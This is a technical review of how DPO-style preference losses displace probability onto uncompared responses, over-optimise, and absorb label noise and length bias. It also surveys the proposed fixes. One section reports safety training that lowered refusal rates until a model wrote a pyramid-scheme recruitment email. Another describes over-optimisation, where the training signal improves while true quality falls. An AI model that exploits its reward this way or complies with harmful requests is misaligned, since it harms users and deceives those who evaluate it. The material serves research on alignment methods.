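In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a prompt that has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.4, and B and C 0.3 each. The dataset holds one pair, in which B beat A. Multiplying the probabilities of A and B by 0.9 lowers them to 0.36 and 0.27. Both log ratios fall by 0.105, so the gap between them is still zero and the DPO loss stays at 0.693. The probability of C rises from 0.3 to 0.37, although no judge has compared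 C with another response.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss still minimises it after the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt are multiplied by a common factor, however the policy spreads the remaining probability over uncompared responses.

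A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so lowering the probability of both responses in one preference pair frees very little for other responses. But the same weights produce every response, so a training step that makes one refusal less likely tends to make similar refusals less likely too, and together they can lose a lot of probability.

IPO, SLiC, REBEL and GPO are also insensitive to this scaling, because they use only the difference between the two log probabilities. SimPO uses the difference between per-token averages, so its loss stays the same when both averages fall equally. KTO's loss does respond to such a shift, but only slightly in the pair worked through earlier. ORPO's SFT term penalises falling likelihood directly, because it grows whenever the chosen response loses probability.

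### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They first trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the steepest drop. The opposite answer, "Yes", had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". IPO produced a similar collapse.

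The proposed explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with a hidden vector representing the text so far. On one-word answers, DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When "No" is chosen over "Never", the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. In Gemma-2B, the difference has a component of only 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it. The push therefore raises the score of "No" only slightly, and can raise the scores of unrelated tokens more if their vectors align with the perpendicular component.

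For longer responses, let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the hidden vectors at every position in the chosen and rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2.$$

A higher CHES score means that the chosen and rejected responses are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The exact expression weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES is an approximation because Razin and colleagues set all these coefficients to one after finding that they were mostly positive.

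CHES still predicted well how far the likelihood of chosen responses would fall. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each subset. The likelihood of chosen responses fell further with each higher-scoring subset, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

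The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They marked refusals as better than non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs should have increased refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. In one Llama example, the prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both responses in the preference pair were refusals, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

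For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the likelihood of one refusal to favour another that was nearly identical. The size of the drop is partly due to the set-up. Razin and colleagues trained only on unsafe prompts and used the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, 5e-6. The drop might be much smaller with a lower learning rate and mixed data.

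Adding an SFT term to the loss on the same pairs stopped the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of those pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, roughly 18 of 370, raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the drop returned when more were kept.

The change in the average log probability of the chosen responses shows something odd about this comparison:

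| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering improved refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did, even though most of the drop in the chosen responses' probability under plain DPO remained. The SFT term restored that probability but improved refusal rates less. A likely reason is that the filtered set consists mainly of pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, so training on it can make refusals more likely overall even if a particular refusal becomes less likely. The SFT term leaves the near-identical pairs in training and rewards the exact wording of each chosen response. If neither response in a pair is a refusal, it trains the model to imitate the compliant answer marked as chosen.

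Filtering by CHES is still a loss-level change because it uses only the stored text and the model in training. DPO also avoided the drop when Razin and colleagues replaced the pairs with human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from many models, but that requires new data.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that filtering discards comparisons that may still be useful. Their method makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. A change that multiplies both likelihoods by 0.9 fails this check because it makes the chosen response less likely. They apply the method to pairs whose responses are about equally likely under the reference policy, and report better length-controlled win rates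 than existing methods across several model families.

### Interference between pairs

Similarity within a pair is only one source of displacement. Let $g$ be the gradient of a response's log probability and $w_j$ the DPO weight on pair $j$. With a small learning rate η, one step on a batch changes the log probability of the chosen response in pair $i$ by approximately

$$\eta\beta\sum_j w_j\; g_{c,i}\cdot\big(g_{c,j}-g_{r,j}\big).$$

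The term with $j=i$ is the pair's effect on itself. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* that this term helps the chosen response only if $\|g_c\|^2 > g_c\cdot g_r$. The condition fails when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. CHES has the same form, with hidden vectors in place of gradients.

The other terms come from the rest of the batch, and Kim and colleagues measured their effect. For each of 64 prompts, they collected a chosen response, a rejected response, an unrelated response, and a light rewording of the chosen one. They first took one gradient step on each pair by itself. The chosen response and its rewording became more likely, even though the rewording was not in the training pair. The rejected response became less likely, and the unrelated one hardly changed. They then took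 one step on the whole batch, and many of the same chosen responses became less likely.

So the likelihood of a chosen response can rise when its pair is trained alone but fall when other pairs are in the batch, because a rejected response to one prompt may resemble the chosen response to another. A filter such as CHES, which scores each pair separately, can't detect this. The experiment covers a single step on a small batch, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much of the displacement in a full training run comes from interference between pairs.

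### Adding an anchor to the loss

The simplest repair adds an SFT term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$, which always pushes the chosen response up. DPOP, a loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, pushes only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability. With $\Delta$ again standing for a response's log ratio, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_c-\Delta_r-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_c)\big]\Big).$$

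Scaling both responses in the three-response example by 0.9 makes $\Delta_c$ equal to −0.105, which subtracts 0.105λ from the bracket and raises the loss.

Im and colleagues instead hold the pair's total steady. Their N-DPO averages DPO's log probabilities over length and adds

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

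where $\bar\pi$ is the probability of a response raised to the power of one over its length. The chosen response can still gain at the rejected one's expense, but the penalty grows if the two rise or fall together.

They trained three models on UltraFeedback with each repair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average change on seven knowledge and common-sense benchmarks in brackets.

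| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 (−2.80) | 21.72 (−3.25) | 8.96 (−1.58) |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.11 (+3.88) | 4.12 (+0.53) | 2.69 (−4.89) |
| DPOP | 18.22 (+0.81) | 15.92 (+1.38) | 4.42 (+1.28) |
| N-DPO | 25.48 (−0.98) | 24.97 (+3.04) | 9.88 (+0.72) |

DPOP barely changed two of the models' AlpacaEval scores and lowered the third's. Its anchor seems to have prevented much of the learning as well as the displacement. The SFT term did more damage. After training with it, Llama's implicit reward ranked only 37.67% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, compared with 74.71% after plain DPO. Imitating the dataset's responses probably outweighed learning from the comparisons, and those responses may be worse than what a well-tuned chat model already writes.

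N-DPO improved on DPO in both respects for all three models. The paper's text gives Llama's gain on AlpacaEval 2 as over 20%, but the scores work out at 15%. Part of any gain might come from averaging over length, so Im and colleagues also tested N-DPO with λ set to zero, which removes the penalty. Performance was better with the penalty. The penalty was less useful for SimPO. It raised OLMo's win rate from 5.15% to 8.70%, lowered Llama's from 26.74% to 25.54%, and hardly changed Mistral's.

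### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

DPO without an anchor beat DPOP on AlpacaEval for every model in that table, so letting chosen responses fall can't be wholly bad. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that some fall is unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so those responses look roughly like samples from it. Their average log ratio is then

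$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy, good or bad. When they plotted win rates against the size of this fall, quality first rose and then declined. They conclude that falling likelihood can even be necessary for improvement. The argument is weaker when the chosen responses are the better half of samples from the reference policy, because a policy can then favour them over the rest.

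A whole response's probability can also fall because of very few tokens. In Im and colleagues' DPO run on Llama, most tokens' log probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but in a typical response the largest drop was about 10, which made that token about 22,000 times less likely. If the model has only stopped using one phrase, the stored response becomes very unlikely, but the model can still produce close paraphrases. This fits DPO's good record in chat training, which Razin and colleagues also take as a sign that displacement there is often benign.

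The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that the likelihood of chosen responses falls, and the harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. This is easy to check in refusal training, where a response either refuses or complies. In open-ended chat, neither the loss nor the probability of the responses in the dataset shows which other responses have become more likely.

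### Over-optimisation

The rise and decline in win rate is an example of over-optimisation, in which further training improves the training signal while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for methods with a separate reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised a policy against a proxy.

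DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found the same over-optimisation pattern. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's summaries. Win rates rose with distance from the reference policy and then fell. With a small β, which lets the model move far from the reference policy, win rates in most 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

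They fitted these results with the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

with the win rate as $R$ and constants $a$ and $b$ estimated from the runs. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. It halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a hump without singling out this formula.

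The 1B model drifted furthest, and its win rate fell almost at once. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β, as its finite target would suggest, and at 6.9B its win rate showed little or no decline. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly tracked the win rate, so a developer would have to judge fresh outputs to know when to stop training.

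### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that over-optimisation happens at least partly because the algorithm uses the dataset badly, rather than entirely because the dataset lacks information. They argue that the KL penalty is too small when the policy moves into regions where the data are thin.

Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to 1%. The ratio is 10,000. The response adds $0.01\times\log 10{,}000$, or about 0.09, to the KL divergence, which is a small price. The data probably contain no example of it, so its learned reward could be badly wrong. Now average the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, giving $C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$. The same response adds 100. This average is, apart from constants, the χ² divergence, and the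 Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why it is the relevant quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r-r^*| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\hat r-r^*)^2}.$$

The left side is the average error of the learned reward $\hat r$ against the true reward $r^*$ on the policy's responses. The last factor is the typical error on the reference policy's responses, which more data can shrink. If $C^\pi$ is 100, the average error on the policy's responses can be ten times the typical error on the reference policy's.

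The χPO loss combines a χ² penalty with the KL penalty. It changes DPO only by replacing $\log t$ with $t+\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If one response keeps its reference probability and another has a reward higher by 10β, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the second response's reference probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while χPO's multiplies it by about 8.8.

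Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well and is never much worse than the reference policy. DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover every policy it might choose, and they show that adding an SFT term does not provide one for realistic language models. Their proof requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, and that the model can represent a suitable policy. Public datasets of responses written by other models break the third condition. They also show that no algorithm can achieve this guarantee without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

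χPO restrains large increases in probability but hardly restrains decreases, since $\log t$ dominates $t+\log t$ when $t$ is small. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for a penalty that deals with decreases. An f-divergence averages a function $f(t)$ over the reference policy's responses, and each suitable $f$ produces a DPO-style loss with $f'(t)$ in place of $\log t$. They prove that $f$ need not be convex, which widens the choice.

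They also prove that penalising only the stored responses would give the same loss. Under that narrower penalty, if some uncompared response has at least as high a reward as the stored ones, the ideal policy gives every stored response at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the ratio at which $f$ is smallest. For DPO, $c$ is about 0.37, so every stored response would lose probability. Avoiding this requires $c$ to be at least 1, but they have not shown that this is sufficient. Their loss, SquaredPO, meets the requirement with $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$.

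They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. The last three rows show the percentage of wins against the model before training, as judged by GPT-4.

| | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of $t$ in the loss | $\log t$ | $t+\log t$ | $(\log t)/t$ |
| Ratio $c$ where $f$ is smallest | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Wins after 1 pass | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
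| Wins after 2 passes | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| Wins after 4 passes | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but no method improved much on the starting model. The highest score came from DPO after one pass, so stopping early would have worked as well as changing the loss. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings throughout, so tuning might have helped SquaredPO.

Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Among chosen responses whose likelihood fell during the first training pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues attribute the difference to SquaredPO's effective β, which grows as a response's probability shrinks.

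The formula suggests a further reason, which is that SquaredPO's gradient on a pair vanishes early. In this experiment β was 0.01. With the chosen response at its reference probability and the rejected one at a thousandth of its own, SquaredPO's margin is about 69, and the pair has practically no gradient left. DPO's margin at the same point is 0.07, and its gradient weight is still 0.48. SquaredPO does not directly penalise the move in the 0.9 example. If the chosen response is at its reference probability and the rejected one at half of its own, scaling both by 0.9 widens the gap in $(\log t)/t$ from 1.39 to 1.66, which lowers the loss.

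### What an anchor can guarantee

DPOP and the SFT term resist a fall in the chosen response's probability, N-DPO resists a change in the pair's total probability, and χPO limits how far any response's probability can rise above its reference value. These anchors can keep training from badly damaging a good model, as they did for refusals and for long training on summaries.

None of these loss changes adds information about response C in the three-response example. The stored pair is B over A whether C is the best answer available or dangerous, so a given loss produces the same gradients and the same policy in both cases. C may gain probability by accident under plain DPO. N-DPO is designed to keep C's probability near 0.3, which is too low if C is excellent and too high if it is dangerous.

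An anchor therefore relies on the reference policy's probabilities for any response the judges did not compare. This was reasonable for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused about three-quarters of the unsafe prompts, but it is a poor choice where the reference policy's most likely answer is wrong. A model can sometimes infer the quality of C from features C shares with A or B, but the accuracy of that inference depends on the comparisons in the dataset, and the anchor cannot check it.

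## Loss changes aimed at wrong labels and length bias

The anchors in the previous section treat every recorded comparison as correct. But judges sometimes misread a response or prefer an answer because it is longer. Researchers have tried to correct both problems by changing the loss.

*ROPO* (2024) points out that DPO can amplify wrong labels because its gradient weight is largest when the policy favours the response labelled as worse. Suppose the policy favours the better response by a margin of 2. The weight is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, if the pair is labelled correctly and $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, if the label is wrong, which is more than seven times as large.

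### Two corrections for random flips

The simplest model of label noise flips each label with the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. DPO's loss is $L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin between implicit rewards. If the label is wrong, the correct loss is $L(-m)$.

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{cons}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)+\varepsilon\,L(-m).$$

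*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes this as training on soft labels. With ε at 0.2, the training target is an 80% preference for the chosen response instead of 100%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term and rescale:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

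This loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Let $m$ now be the margin in the true order. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and the loss is $L_{\text{rob}}(m)$. With probability ε it is wrong and the loss is $L_{\text{rob}}(-m)$. In the average, $L(m)$ has the coefficient

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}=1,$$

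and the two $L(-m)$ terms, $-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and $+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, cancel. The table shows the result for ε = 0.2 and a margin of 1.

| Loss | Label correct | Label flipped | Average, weighted 0.8 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Conservative | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| Robust | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Only the robust loss recovers the clean value of 0.313.

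Conservative DPO and robust DPO correct for wrong labels by changing DPO's gradient weight in opposite directions. Conservative DPO subtracts ε, so the weight reaches zero when the margin reaches $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so for the same ε the weight never falls below 0.33. This gives every pair a larger weight than DPO does, including the mislabelled ones, so the method depends on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

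The robust loss works only if the model learns from many similar pairs at once. A model large enough to memorise each pair could keep increasing the margin on a wrong label, because the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main guarantee for a simpler class of policies with bounded parameters. To match the accuracy of DPO on clean labels, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

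### Tests with injected noise

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them to create noisy labels. After 1,000 steps, DPO had a mean sentiment score of 0.99 when trained on clean labels and 0.88 when trained on noisy ones. With noisy labels, robust DPO scored 0.99 and conservative DPO scored 0.83.

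The formulas explain why conservative DPO did worse than no correction. If the true preference is certain and 40% of labels are wrong, plain DPO trains the model toward a 60% preference. Conservative DPO softens those labels again and trains it toward $0.6^2+0.4^2$, or 52%, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% that means no preference.

This test suits robust DPO because the flips were random. Chowdhury and colleagues also used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH), whose noise rate is unknown. They tried four values of ε and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the SFT model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

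A later test is less favourable. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on UltraFeedback with up to 30% of the labels flipped. A reward model compared this model's answers to the 80 Vicuna benchmark questions with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The table shows win rates at each flip rate.

| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
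|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

The first row of the table may come from a loss other than robust DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO "rDPO", but Cho and colleagues' list of baselines credits rDPO to "Park et al., 2024". That is apparently *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), whose R-DPO is a length penalty. The table also lacks plain DPO trained on the flipped labels, so it can't show whether rDPO was better than no correction. With 80 questions, each score has a standard error of five or six points.

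The other two methods look for individual wrong labels. ROPO reduces the influence of uncertain pairs and filters some out. PLC-DPO compares each pair's margin with a running average. If the policy strongly contradicts the label, it trains mostly on the reversed pair. If the evidence is weak, it discourages a large gap in either direction. With 20% of labels flipped, its weights distinguished a flipped pair from an unflipped one about 73% of the time. PLC-DPO's lead was similar before Cho and colleagues added any noise, so much of its advantage does not come from correcting the injected flips.

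### Misjudging the flip rate

Both formulas need a value for ε, which developers rarely know. If the true flip rate is $e$ but the developer assumes ε, the same algebra gives the average robust loss as

$$\frac{(1-e-\varepsilon)\,L(m)+(e-\varepsilon)\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the estimated noise rate is too low, some label noise remains uncorrected. For example, if 20% of labels are wrong but the loss assumes 10%, the training target is a preference probability of 87.5% instead of the 100% that clean labels would give. If the estimate is too high, the second coefficient becomes negative, so the average loss can fall without limit as the margin grows. The policy then becomes overconfident, which noise correction is meant to prevent.

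The effect also appears in vote shares. If a share $q$ of the labels favours one response, the target preference under robust DPO is $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed flip rate. When 70% of the labels favour a response, an assumed flip rate of 10% gives a target of 75%, 20% gives 83%, and 30% gives 100%. Any higher rate gives an impossible preference above 100%.

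### Three explanations for a 70/30 vote

Suppose 70 of 100 judges prefer answer A to answer B. The true preference might be 70/30. It might also be 90/10, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, since $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.7$. Or B might be the better answer, preferred by 60% of judges on quality alone, while a shared liking for something else about A shifts the vote to 70/30 in A's favor.

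Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the weights that would correct each case. If η is the true preference for A and $q$ the observed share, a vote for A should count

$$\frac{\eta/(1-\eta)}{q/(1-q)}$$

times as much as a vote for B.

| Explanation | True preference for A | Correct weight of a vote for A, relative to B |
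|---|---|---|
| A quarter of labels flipped | 90% | 3.9 |
| No errors | 70% | 1 |
| Shared bias towards A | 40% | 0.29 |

The data are identical in all three cases, so any rule that computes weights from the data alone produces the same weights, and those weights can be right for at most one explanation. More votes don't help, because they only make the 70% estimate more precise.

Random flips are the milder problem because, at rates below one-half, they never change which answer has the majority. If a developer wrongly assumes that some labels were flipped, A still ranks above B and only the strength of the preference is wrong. With a shared bias, the order is wrong. PLC-DPO could make this worse, because a policy that has learned the bias from most pairs would disagree with the labels of the judges who resisted it, and the method would tend to reverse those labels.

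Qu and colleagues use consistency as a substitute for the unknown true preference. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then train the weights so that the model's preferences stay the same after the rewording. This can expose arbitrary judgements, but it would not expose a consistent preference for the more flattering answer.

Knowing who cast each vote only partly helps correct for annotator bias. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each annotator a bias parameter that raises the score of any response with a chosen attribute. The paper proves that, when enough annotators judge the same pairs, the votes determine how the biases differ between annotators but not their average level. Adding a constant to the true reward for the attribute and subtracting it from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

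They tested this by adding signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulating 60 annotators who, on average, favoured names associated with women and with Black people. The reference policy used each kind of name about half the time. DPO raised the probability of the favoured kinds of name to between 96% and 99%. A method that reweights groups of annotators removed only 4% to 18% of that shift, since a bias that all groups share does not appear as disagreement. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95%. It had outside information, because the researchers specified which names should not matter and used the reference policy's balance as the standard.

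### Weights from a weaker model

Another model can supply outside information about each label. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model of 125 or 500 million parameters on the human labels for 30% of a dataset. It then labels the remaining pairs, and a larger model trains on those labels. If the small model gives the two responses scores $s_c$ and $s_r$, the pair's weight is

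$$2\big(\sigma(s_c-s_r)-0.5\big).$$

A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, while a gap of 3 gives 0.91. The larger model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the small model scores far apart.

A reward model scored the trained model's response above that of its SFT starting point 69.1% of the time with confidence weights, 65.7% with an earlier method that uses a small model's labels without weights, and 65.8% with human labels on the same pairs. These figures are averages over three losses, three datasets and two pairs of models. In one comparison, weighted training with 20% of the human labels slightly beat DPO with all of them, by 70.3% to 69.7%, but each figure comes from a single run.

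Part of the gain over the earlier method comes from better labels rather than from the weights. The new small models agreed with held-out human labels 64.8% of the time, compared with 54.9% for models trained the earlier way. A cleaner test of the weights changed only the weighting formula. A flatter version, whose weights never fell below one-half, averaged 69.4%, compared with 72.7% for the formula above.

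A small model that agrees with people less than two-thirds of the time can still be useful if many human errors are random, because it learns the common pattern and is most confident where that pattern is clearest. But it would also learn any bias that people share. A small model that fitted the 70/30 vote exactly would give the pair a weight of 0.4 under all three explanations.

### Why length affects the loss

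Length bias is a shared bias, but length is an unusually easy feature to measure. Part of the bias comes from the labels. Park and colleagues found that chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the HH data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. Yet DPO models trained on these data wrote answers about twice as long on average.

The way the loss is computed also contributes to length bias. A response's log probability is a sum with one term for each token. At an average of −1 per token, a 100-token response has a log probability of −100 and a 200-token response has −200. If a loss compares these sums directly and the chosen response is longer, training must inflate its token probabilities to offset the extra negative terms. Meng and colleagues warn that this can lead to degenerate text.

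DPO subtracts the reference policy's log probability, which removes the longer response's initial disadvantage, but changes during training still add up over tokens. Suppose training raises the log probability of every token by 0.01. A 300-token chosen response gains 3 and a 100-token rejected one gains 1, so the gap between them grows by 2. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, explains that the margin then partly reflects length rather than quality.

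Park and colleagues found that length bias was worst outside the training data. On stored responses, DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On responses generated by the trained policies, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward.

### Averaging and penalties

Length normalisation divides a response's summed log probability, or log ratio, by its number of tokens. In the example, both responses then gain 0.01 per token and the gap disappears. SimPO's loss normalises log probabilities this way, and *Limite 1B* applies the same normalisation to DPO's log ratios.

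Park and colleagues instead subtract $\alpha$ times the response's length from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is length in tokens. With α at 0.01, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer starts with a margin of 0.5, so its gradient weight is 0.38 instead of 0.5. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. The loss attributes part of each longer response's win to length and learns less from it.

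On both datasets, the penalty shortened answers without significantly changing win rates at the same β. GPT-4, which judged the answers, tends to rate longer ones higher, so an unchanged win rate at a shorter length suggests better content. On the dialogue data, plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and by then its answers had almost doubled in length. The penalised model kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers little more than half as long.

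AlpacaEval 2 can help check such gains. Its length-controlled win rate comes from a regression that separates the effects of length and quality, then sets the length difference to zero (*SP^2DPO*, 2026). The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates from Meng and colleagues. The base models first received SFT on public data, while the chat models were already tuned for conversation.

| Training | Mistral base | Mistral chat | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 chat |
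|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 18.2 / 15.5 | 40.3 / 37.9 |
| DPO with length penalty | 17.4 / 12.8 | 27.3 / 24.5 | 17.6 / 14.4 | 41.1 / 37.8 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 / 13.2 | 19.1 / 19.7 | – | – |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 34.8 | 22.0 / 20.3 | 44.7 / 40.5 |

The penalty raised the length-controlled score in three of four cases, but by more than a point in only one. Averaging made a far larger difference to SimPO. Removing it lowered the length-controlled scores by 9.6 and 13.0 points, and the models wrote long, repetitive text.

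SimPO needs averaging because it has no reference policy to offset length, so these drops don't predict what averaging would add to DPO. Cho and colleagues added averaging to DPO and got an average win rate of 51.2% against plain DPO, nearly a tie. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), length normalisation significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks. One reason is that dividing by length also weakens the KL penalty unless the developer raises β. *Limite 1B* uses a β of 5, which for a 100-token response is equivalent to 0.05 on the summed log ratio.

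*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% when researchers changed only the requested length. Gains of a point or two may therefore still reflect length.

### Why other biases are harder to remove

A program can count the tokens in every stored response with very little compute. A loss that includes these counts can separate length from other reasons for a preference without a new judge.

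We can't tell from the count how much length should matter, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 30,847 judgements by real annotators. With a 500-million-parameter model, DPO lengthened answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and the length penalty brought them back to 311. But the penalty overcorrected, and the model favoured shorter responses even where annotators preferred longer ones. BA-DPO, which adjusts the size of the correction during training, reached 341 tokens with no clear bias towards shorter or longer answers. At the penalty's published strength, answers fell to 138 tokens and used more Markdown than under DPO, so formatting had partly replaced length as a superficial feature of the answers.

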